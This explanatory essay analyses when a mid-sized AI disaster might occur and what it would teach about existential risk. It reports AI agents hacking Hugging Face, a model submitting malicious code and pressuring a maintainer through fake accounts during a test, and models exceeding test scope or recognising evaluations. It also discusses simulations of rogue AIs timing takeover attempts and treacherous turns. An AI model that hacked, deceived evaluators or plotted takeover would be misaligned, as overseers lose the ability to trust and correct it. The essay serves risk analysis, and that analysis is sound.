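# When a Mid-Sized AI Disaster Happens: Early Incidents from Weak Systems and Late Incidents near Transformative AI

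## What a mid-sized AI disaster is and why its timing matters

A mid-sized AI disaster is an event that people attribute to artificial intelligence and that does severe harm, from hundreds of deaths or comparable damage upward, without ending civilization or permanently crippling it. Many researchers who study AI risk fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A smaller disaster beforehand could make that outcome more or less likely. It could push governments and companies to take precautions they had put off. It could also provoke a rushed response to the wrong problem, or end with a repair and a widespread belief that the danger has passed.

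Much depends on how capable AI is when the disaster happens. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An early incident comes from systems far below that level, years before the point of no return, after which no human response can prevent an existential catastrophe. A late incident comes from systems close to that level, months or less before the point of no return. If no such point comes, the remaining time runs until transformative AI arrives.

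### How large is mid-sized

Writers and legislators set very different minimum sizes for an AI disaster. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, had in mind an event about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so his floor is around 300 deaths. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) count an event as a failure only if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they add that their argument also works with other definitions.

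Legal thresholds are much lower. *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems at a given time), sets its threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion until legislators adopted California's wording.

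Other definitions avoid numbers. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), describes an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Sixty deaths on a small island might therefore qualify even if three hundred across a rich country did not. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), uses severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun) to grade events in which people lose control of an AI system. Its middle grade, "bounded" loss of control, covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. This is close to a mid-sized disaster, but it excludes attacks in which an AI does exactly what a terrorist tells it to do.

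Two people who disagree about whether a mid-sized disaster would change policy may be picturing different events, one with three hundred deaths and the other with ten thousand. Three hundred is the toll of a large air crash, and the public might react to it as they would to a crash. Ten thousand is more than three times the toll of 11 September.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system controls the oxygen supply, ventilators and drug pumps in several hundred hospitals. One night it fails everywhere at once, and 3,000 patients die before staff can take over by hand. That death toll is ten times Bensinger's minimum but less than a third of the philosophers' minimum.

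### Near misses and warning shots

Suppose instead that a technician in the first hospital notices the oxygen pressure falling and shuts the system off across the network, and nobody dies. The same fault is now a near miss, an event that could have done serious harm but did not. Official definitions differ on whether to count it. Perset and Aranda put near misses under "AI hazards" and keep "AI incident" for actual harm. The EU AI Act also limits "serious incidents" to harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events. California requires developers to report one kind of event before anyone is hurt, namely a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically but AI has no widely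 adopted system for this, so some lessons that could be learned without anyone being harmed probably go unrecorded.

Incidents that "could have" been disasters also differ in what would have had to change. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) comments on an essay of the same name by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote the essay in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He warned that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage". The hospital near miss would have become a disaster with bad luck, whereas the swarm would have needed more capability, which developers keep adding. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers,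 perhaps at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

A warning shot is an AI event short of existential catastrophe that could lead people to take the existential risk more seriously, whether or not it does. The metaphor is a little misleading, because a ship's captain fires a warning shot to send a message, and nobody stages an AI accident for that purpose. The term therefore describes a reaction as much as an event, and definitions differ in which they emphasize. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* defines it by the event, as a public display of misalignment that falls short of existential harm. A much stricter usage in online debates requires the event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics, a standard that COVID-19 probably did not meet for pandemic risk. Bensinger's definition falls between these two, requiring an event that people widely perceive AI to have caused.

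The effect of an AI disaster depends a lot on how people perceive it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* treats a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows, and sets out conditions for that. The event has to come early enough and be sudden and surprising. People have to blame AI, whether or not it was really responsible, and they have to turn against further AI development instead of calling for more of it. A usable policy also has to be ready. One of the paper's candidate warning shots, a pandemic that began with help from a chatbot, could kill millions and still fail because investigators might never trace it to the chatbot. A warning shot also doesn't need victims. Another candidate is catching an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Holly Elmore attacks the habit of assuming that smaller disasters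 would by themselves bring people round.

### Accident, misuse and misalignment

The 3,000 deaths could have come about in at least three ways, and on the first morning they might look identical.

In an accident, the system does harm that neither it nor anyone behind it was aiming at. In the hospital case, an update may have changed the units on a pressure sensor, so that the controller read a shortage as a surplus. In a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call these cases mistakes. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. If so, researchers can learn a good deal about hospitals and sensors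 from the hospital accident, but not much about existential risk. Stix and colleagues, however, argue that malfunctions could still occur after researchers had worked out how to give AI the right aims, and that a malfunction could itself set off a loss of control in a society that had given AI enough access and authority.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm. Here an extortion gang directs an AI agent to break into the hospital network, and the agent obeys. The lessons concern who can access capable models, how developers guard them and how quickly defenders can patch their systems. The incident raises few questions about whether AI systems can be trusted to pursue the aims their developers intended, and the public may direct its anger at the gang.

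Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, the controller might have been rewarded in training for keeping alarms rare, and learned to suppress alarms instead of preventing the emergencies that trigger them. Shah and colleagues apply the term only when the system knows, in the broad sense of having the information, that its developer would not want the outcome, and acts anyway. Misalignment bears most directly on the fear that a far stronger system might one day work against people in general. It is also the hardest cause to establish, because investigators have to show what information the system had and what it did with it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of today's AI agents may not support that kind of tracing. The causes can also combine, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape.

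### Two clocks

"Early" and "late" can refer to either of two measurements. One is the time remaining before transformative AI, in months and years. The other is capability distance, or how much frontier systems must still improve to reach it. The two agree while progress is steady, so there is no need to specify which is meant.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI improves without large jumps relative to its inputs, chiefly computing power and research effort, but they don't assume that it improves gradually in calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, those inputs could grow faster and faster, leaving "very little calendar time" to notice a problem and react.

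Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI is twelve steps of improvement away and the field now advances two steps a year. At a constant pace, it would arrive in six years. If the pace doubles every year, it would arrive in about two years and four months, with more than seven of the twelve steps falling in the final twelve months. A disaster at the start of that period would be early in terms of capability, but officials who planned on six years would have well under half that time.

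A slowdown could instead leave more time than the systems' capabilities would suggest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, favours an international halt to frontier development that might last decades. Under such a halt, even a disaster from fairly advanced systems could leave plenty of time before transformative AI. The time remaining therefore affects how people respond to a disaster, but also depends partly on their response.

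The system at fault need not be a frontier system. Hospitals keep equipment for a long time, so a controller built on a ten-year-old model could fail two months before transformative AI. The world would then get evidence about an obsolete system and have no time to use it.

### The same failure at three dates

We can set that complication aside and imagine the failure at three different dates. Each time, the controller is near the frontier of its day and 3,000 people die.

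If a disaster happened ten years before transformative AI, a public inquiry could take two years and still leave eight. Legislators could pass a poor law, see it fail and amend it, but the failed model would be many generations out of date by the time transformative AI arrived. If the disaster happened two years before, inquiry and legislation would have to run at the same time, and engineers could reasonably treat the failed system as a forerunner of what was coming. If it happened two months before, they might still be recovering the logs. Barnett and Scher estimate that building the means to halt dangerous AI work would likely take months or more, even if world leaders and AI companies decided to do it tomorrow. With two months left, a government could use only the powers and plans it already had.

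The simplest reason to prefer an early disaster is that it leaves more time to respond. Laws, treaties and safety research take a long time, and Barnett and Scher think the research needed to reliably shape the goals of advanced systems may take decades. Bensinger put the chance of any warning shot of the size described above at only 12 percent, and raised the possibility that one might come six weeks before the end instead of six years, too late to make a difference.

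A late disaster would provide better evidence than an early one because its lessons are more likely to transfer, meaning that they still hold for stronger systems. Rules based on the ten-year-old hospital controller might fix faults that later systems don't have and miss the ones they do. A failure in a system only slightly weaker than transformative AI would make that kind of error less likely, and would make it harder for sceptics to dismiss the concern as speculative.

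People could react well or badly to a failure at either time. After an early failure, hospitals would restore manual controls and the deaths would stop, and the public might conclude, with some reason, that institutions can handle AI accidents. A late failure would be harder to dismiss, but the people responding to it would be frightened and hurried, and a rival country or company might respond by speeding up its AI development.

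The example holds the death toll constant, but in reality it would vary, because more capable systems with more equipment under their control can generally do more damage. Cappelen and colleagues build on this to argue that if some failure is certain, measures that only postpone it may make things worse.

### Where the frontier stands in December 2026

The assumption that the early disaster is still to come depends on forecasts of AI progress, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated its speed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checks predictions against eighteen months of progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94 percent by September. AI has also solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Yet Todd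 finds no large effect so far on GDP or employment, so transformative AI, on the definition above, has not arrived.

Some AI developers and forecasters think transformative AI may be near. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and called for slowing it so that risk prevention could keep up. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, founder of Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI across a broad range of abilities within two to three years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks an earlier milestone: when a leading AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts that in mid-2027 if progress continues at three quarters of the pace in *AI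 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not think safety researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

These are guesses, and they vary widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives one forecaster's estimate of a 20 percent chance that even the coding milestone will not be reached by January 2035, in which case a disaster next year would clearly be early. But if Hassabis is right, and human-level AI proves transformative soon after it appears, the ten-year version of the hospital failure would have happened around 2018 or 2019, and the two-year version would happen about now.

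## At what capability level the first disaster is likely to come

The time between the first disaster and transformative AI depends on when each occurs. Forecasts estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and there are reasons to think the disaster's timing won't be random. If an AI system causes the disaster deliberately, the date depends on which system acts first, and that may well be one that badly overestimates its chances of success.

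### The most overconfident system moves first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024), a blog post named after a video-game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, argues that some AIs will try to seize power too early. An AI that means to seize power has to decide when to stop preparing and attack. If it attacks too early, people will defeat it and delete it, but if it waits too long, its developer may replace it or a rival AI may seize power first. The right moment is very hard to estimate, because it depends on how people all over the world would respond, and the AI can't rehearse without exposing itself. The AIs that overestimate their chances will attack before the others.

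In titotal's simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs exist at the same time and prepare in secret. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of victory, say 80 percent. The true answer is 10 years, and the estimates follow a bell curve centred on that figure with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds of them lie between 8 and 12. Over repeated runs, the first attack most often comes at about 3.8 years, from an AI that has greatly underestimated the time it needs. With only 10 AIs, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years.

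This is because the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest estimate, and a larger group is more likely to include a very low one. Among 1,000 estimates, about one should fall in the lowest thousandth of the bell curve, which lies below 3.8 years, a little over three standard deviations under the average. For an exact figure, let F(t) be the chance that a single estimate is below t years. The chance that all N estimates are above t is then (1 − F(t))^N, and the area under that curve is the expected date of the first attack.

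| Number of hostile AIs | Expected date of first attack | Chance that none attacks before year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 1 in 1,024 |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 1 in 8 |

These averages are slightly lower than titotal's figures, which are the most frequent results, because occasional very early attacks pull the averages down. Even with three AIs, the first attack probably comes too soon.

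The result depends heavily on how widely the AIs' estimates vary. With 1,000 AIs and a standard deviation of 1 year instead of 2, the first attack is expected at 6.8 years. With a standard deviation of 3 years, one of them attacks almost immediately. Nobody knows the right value. titotal thinks 2 years is generous to the AIs, because human estimates on comparable questions vary much more.

The timing of the first attack also depends on whether the AIs make their mistakes independently. A developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and rival developers train on much of the same text, so an error in one system may recur in most of the others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected first attack among 1,000 AIs is at about 8 years, and there is roughly a one in seven chance that none of them attacks early, because all of them are too cautious. A thousand near-copies behave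 more like a handful of independent AIs. titotal instead expects very different AIs trained under very different conditions, and counts successive versions of a model as separate AIs.

Developers release models one after another, so titotal also ran a version in which new models appear over five years. The preparation time an AI actually needs falls from 10 years for the first model to 1 year for the last, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came at 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The last and most capable model arrives in year five and isn't ready until year six, by which time a much weaker one has usually revealed the danger by attacking too early. People would have about four years to act on the warning.

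However, a capable late model can also strike first. This happened when titotal spread the releases over 50 years, with the required preparation falling from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation from 10 years to about a month. Even a reckless early model planned to prepare for about 70 years, while a model released in year 50 needed only one. When titotal cut the first model's requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. A competent first attack therefore requires that capability improve quickly and that early AIs not misjudge themselves too badly.

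A cautious AI could allow for its own errors by waiting to attack until it was 99.999 percent sure of winning. titotal accepts that some AIs might do so, but a single AI that doesn't wait is enough for an early attack. AIs might also cooperate to restrain the reckless ones. titotal doubts this, because no AI could be sure that its partners were rational, and people might discover their plan. Since then, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) have reported in *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before their attack on Hugging Face in July, though not to restrain one another.

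The simulation estimates when the first attack will happen, but that attack may not be the first disaster, because an AI that is bad at judging its chances is probably also bad at attacking. In titotal's imagined history, given alongside the simulation, the earliest rogue AIs are nuisance malware. Later ones crash self-driving cars, and one kills several people to hide a biological factory. After some quiet years, another releases a virus that kills several thousand people. That outbreak is the first incident to meet the minimum used here for a mid-sized disaster, and it comes long after the first attack.

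### Systems that know they would lose

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that failed attacks by AI are unlikely. In his view, an AI below some level of capability can't do enough damage to frighten people, and one above some higher level would succeed if it tried to take over. He thought the range between the two was very narrow, and that an AI inside it would probably realise it wasn't yet capable enough and wait. If so, people might see no serious attempt until one succeeded.

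Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in reply whether the same was true of humans. Plenty of people can kill others in large numbers without any prospect of ruling a country. The two had different events in mind. Kokotajlo was using the strict definition of a warning shot, which requires convincing more than half of the sceptics. He thought little short of an attempted conquest would meet it, because people could dismiss an AI that embezzled money as an isolated case. He agreed that smaller failures were more likely, and that a series of them might persuade people just as well.

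A mid-sized disaster needs only a few hundred deaths, so the range of capability levels is much wider than Kokotajlo's. Nineteen hijackers were enough for the attacks of 11 September 2001. But an AI that needs lasting power for its aims still has little reason to kill three hundred people if doing so gets it shut down. It would have to misjudge the consequences or have little to gain by waiting. Kokotajlo considered the second case, in which an AI gambles on perhaps a 1 percent chance of success, the most plausible route to a failed takeover, and gave it a probability of about 5 percent. titotal thinks such gambles are more likely, because a weak AI that expects a stronger one to replace it has little to lose.

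Christiano expected AI failures to be varied, with AI employees embezzling, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. He expected developers to gradually eliminate these failures until only those of patient, treacherous systems remained. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why this might happen. Weaker systems misbehave more openly because they are worse at predicting what people will detect and correct. As systems get better at this, visible failures should become rarer whether or not the systems' aims have improved. Training can add to the effect, since penalizing a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its developer would catch. The extreme case is Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns against people once it is strong enough.

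The most informative failures can't come very early either. To behave well in testing while planning to seize power later, a system needs some understanding of what it is and of how a test differs from real use. Carlsmith therefore doesn't count false statements by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a warning of this kind. Such warnings would have to come while systems are sophisticated enough to seek power but still clumsy enough to get caught. Carlsmith would rather have them early, but points out that this period could be short or might not occur at all. Recognizing that power is useful may take much the same awareness as recognizing that getting caught would hurt its plans, so a system may learn both at nearly the same time.

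Carlsmith describes the general trend, while titotal focuses on the worst forecaster in the group, so both can be right. Visible failures could become rarer every year without stopping. The remaining ones would come from systems that had misjudged something, and those systems would be able to do more harm than their predecessors. The first deadly act of misalignment would then come fairly late in the sequence, well after the first embarrassing one.

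Very fast progress could shorten the dangerous period so much that no disaster happens in it. In the earlier illustration, transformative AI is twelve steps away. Suppose that during the last two steps, systems can cause a disaster but not win outright. At a constant two steps a year, that period lasts a year. If that pace doubles every year, the period lasts about two and a half months, with fewer models in use and less time for any of them to blunder. titotal concedes that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to world-destroying too quickly. In 2024 titotal thought this extremely unlikely, and added that AIs below the point of runaway improvement might attack first anyway. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

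### Why partial failures still look likely

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that partial failures are more likely than early writers assumed, because developers now retrain and replace their models frequently. A model with its own aims might expect the next round of training to remove them, long before it was strong enough to win. Waiting would then be no safer than acting, and the model might try something desperate, such as seizing its laboratory's computers. The paper acknowledges, however, that a model confident of passing its aims on to its successors could stay quiet without losing them.

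AI systems' abilities are also uneven. A system may be a superb programmer but a poor judge of how a bank, an army or a frightened government would react. Takeover requires many skills at once, most of which the system can never practise, so strength in one area could lead it to attempt something that its weakness in another makes impossible. This unevenness produces the wide variation in estimates that titotal's simulation relies on. The piece also suggests that progress may slow down or stall, which would give clumsy systems more time to fail in public. At the end of 2026, the slowdown argument looks like the weakest of the reasons, since AI advanced faster over the past year than most forecasters expected.

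Frontier systems have failed in public this year, though not by trying to take over. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

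The AIs in titotal's simulation misjudge their odds of winning, but the simulation leaves out the kind of mistake this model made, which was about whether its targets were real people. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. This mistake doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

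The setting can contribute a lot to an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These cases are closer to accidents than to deliberate schemes. All of them left plenty of evidence, and Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that today's AIs still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do from human reviewers, which would mean that visible failures are still occurring.

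### Models that suspect a test

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise when someone is evaluating them. Carlsmith predicted this ambiguity, since better aims and better concealment would both lead to fewer visible failures.

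AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, which makes the ambiguity harder to resolve. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, in 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

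Passing a test can be weaker evidence that a model is aligned if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and runs a test that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes half the time. After a pass, the probability of misalignment falls to about 5 percent. But if a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well until it is over, it always passes too, and the probability stays at 10 percent.

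The 96 percent does not show that Mythos 5.2 is hiding anything, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without changing its behaviour. The figure also comes without a matching rate for ordinary use. A model that suspected a test just as often in real jobs could not use that suspicion to tell when it could safely misbehave. It might even be dangerous because it treated real people as part of an exercise, as Mythos 5 apparently did in July.

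Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is limited. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. The reviewing system found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully, or it might behave more recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake.

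A low figure would not have been reassuring either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an AISI test in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Counting only the suspicions that models write down may therefore miss most of them. These results don't show how many hidden failures there are, if any, but they do make a run of clean test results poor evidence that the period of clumsy misalignment ended because models stopped being misaligned.

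### Accidents and misuse follow another schedule

Unlike the AIs discussed so far, which might have a reason to wait until they could get away with causing a disaster, a faulty hospital controller fails whenever the wrong conditions arise. When the first such disaster happens therefore depends mainly on how many of these systems people have installed and how much they let them control. Suppose 1,000 hospital networks use AI controllers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a failure that kills hundreds. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is about 10 percent. With 10,000 networks and the same risk per controller, it is about 63 percent.

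An AI needs very little intelligence to cause a disaster. titotal notes that a programmable calculator could kill billions if somebody connected it to nuclear launch systems. In another of titotal's examples, an AI that handles deliveries misreads the label on a smallpox sample and sends it to a food laboratory, starting a pandemic. A more capable system would read the label correctly, but people would also trust it with more dangerous deliveries, so accidents can happen at any level of capability.

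titotal applies the same reasoning about overconfidence to misuse, imagining two groups that plan to conquer a small country using AI-controlled drones. One knows it needs ten years of testing, while the other believes the hype, thinks one year is enough, and attacks first and fails. Few people want to rule the world, so there are few plotters and the effect of overconfidence is weaker. Far more people would like to rob a bank vault or take over a large company. Those aims are also much easier to achieve, and titotal expects criminals to achieve them with flawed AI long before anyone could use AI to conquer the world.

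A person bent on mass killing also has less reason to wait than a power-seeking AI does. An AI that needs to survive to pursue its aims loses everything if it gets caught, whereas a terrorist may not mind dying in the attack. The terrorist only needs an AI that is capable enough to do the damage. AI systems will reach that level well before they can defeat everyone who would respond, and the terrorist may not need the best system available.

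The first mid-sized disaster is more likely than not to be an accident or an act of misuse, possibly involving a system some way behind the frontier. Accidents have many chances to happen and can involve systems of any level of intelligence, while misuse needs only a capable tool and a person willing to use it. A deadly failure of misalignment needs a system with aims of its own, the means to kill hundreds of people, and either bad judgement or a reason to gamble. The first disaster due to misalignment would therefore probably come later, from a more capable system and with less time left before transformative AI.

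## Which lessons from weak systems hold for stronger ones

If the first mid-sized disaster is an accident or an act of misuse, investigators will probably be studying a system much weaker than the ones that could threaten everybody. Some kinds of findings apply to stronger systems much better than other kinds do.

After the hospital failure, engineers would draw a technical lesson about what went wrong inside the controller, perhaps only that a pressure sensor reported in the wrong units. Regulators would draw institutional lessons about who should have reported earlier faults, who had the authority to shut the network down and who should compensate the families. The public would draw the political lesson that AI can kill 3,000 people in a night.

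The political lesson holds for stronger systems with little further argument, since a stronger system that controls more equipment could presumably kill more people. But people can use the lesson to support almost any policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI discuss this in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the 11 September attacks, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Similarly, politicians might use a disaster caused by a weak AI to justify banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might instead ask for permission to rush ahead with a better AI for pandemic defence.

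How well an institutional lesson carries over to stronger systems depends on what the resulting rule assumes about the system. A duty to report serious faults works for any model if somebody notices the fault. Amodei, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, expects noticing to get harder, because an AI more powerful than humans would have many more possible actions, including ways of hiding what it does. A shutdown rule assumes that operators can switch the system off and that the hospital can run without it. Both assumptions become less likely to hold as AI takes over more of the work. Liability for 3,000 deaths may push a developer to test more carefully, but it assumes that somebody can collect damages, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe.

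### What NASA learned from Apollo 1

The main dispute is over technical lessons. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire near a leaky cooling line. A door had worn away the wire's insulation. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. The crew had to vent the cabin before they could open the hatch, and the vent controls were behind the fire. NASA built a new spacecraft, and six of its seven attempts to land astronauts on the Moon succeeded.

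Yudkowsky and Soares argue that NASA could learn from the fire because it already had a nearly working spacecraft and understood every component. AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Their example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. They compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison.

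This argument applies to some failures much more than others. If a sensor caused the hospital controller to fail, investigators could find the fault as NASA did, even if they understood little about the model. If the controller had learned to suppress alarms, they would have to find out what in the model caused this. Otherwise they could only penalise suppressed alarms in training and hope that the model didn't hide emergencies in some other way.

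Researchers may be getting closer to that kind of diagnosis. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who audited the neurons of an open model, Qwen3-32B. About 90 percent of them seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 percent looked like arbitrary mixtures of concepts. If that is right, understanding a whole network may be far more feasible than researchers had assumed, though Africa calls this a working hypothesis. Diagnosing a failure would also require working out how the parts interacted. NASA's engineers knew what every component did before the fire, but they still had to work out how a wire, a cooling line and the oxygen had combined.

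People can sometimes draw useful conclusions without examining a model's internals. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, thinks the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face fits a pattern he had already noticed in recent models. The part that talks to users, and apologises for disobeying them, doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He compares it to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who probably believed his own reassurances and learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. If Yudkowsky is right, a model's promise to behave is weak evidence about what it will do as an agent. But his title limits the claim to current AIs, and a differently trained successor might not have this division.

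Engineers also value real accidents because they reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The crashes of the Comet, an early jet airliner, revealed such failures. The AISI test in July is a small example from AI. A theorist might have imagined a model that attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, but the incident gave researchers an actual case to study.

### The first critical try

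Even a perfect post-mortem might examine the wrong kind of system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to become superintelligent and kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down at the last second, so any disaster that people survive would almost have to come from a much weaker AI. The decisive test, which alignment researchers call the "first critical try", would come later, at a level of capability where nobody survives a failure. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* concludes that at least some parts of a system's design will have to rest on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

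In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith ties the idea of a first critical try to the first moment when an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. But he separates the claim that people must get this moment right from the claim that they can't learn enough beforehand. NASA landed people on the Moon at the first attempt because it had practised in safer but similar enough settings. People might also learn from catching AIs in takeover attempts that were bound to fail.

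Christiano makes the same separation in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that there is only one critical try, but expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. He doesn't think any foreseeable way of building AI requires lessons to hold across a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. He also doubts that AIs could hide their abilities until they were ready to attack, since training selects against systems that don't do impressive things. He expects people to see AIs do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design molecular machines.

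Christiano nevertheless thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it until it is too late. He considers this a much bigger problem for institutions than for science. Even if researchers learned what they needed from weak systems, their employers could still go ahead without using it.

Some people who work on alignment have become more confident that small steps are enough. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that the company's safeguards can evolve incrementally with its models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would suffice, argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital and progress has been very smooth. But Leike also described current alignment work as on "easy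 mode", because models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond human level.

A small risk that a fix will fail on the next generation of AI can add up over many generations. Suppose a fix that works on one generation has a 95 percent chance of working on the next. In the earlier illustration, with transformative AI twelve steps away, a fix found now would have about a 54 percent chance of still working by then. A fix found two steps away would have about a 90 percent chance. Developers who test each generation can replace a fix when it stops working, so gradual progress helps them a great deal if their tests reveal the failure. If models learn to recognise the tests, a fix could stop working several generations before anyone finds out.

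Carlsmith thinks people might avoid some critical tries by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over. It would be harder to rule out many AIs coordinating, or seeking power separately within a short period because a war or another AI's rebellion gave them all an opportunity. If two AIs escaped from their developers six months apart, people might deal with the first before the second became a threat, but they might not if the escapes were only days apart. A disaster involving one escaped AI would teach people how to contain one, but they would still have little experience of containing many at once.

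### Whether stronger models fail more randomly

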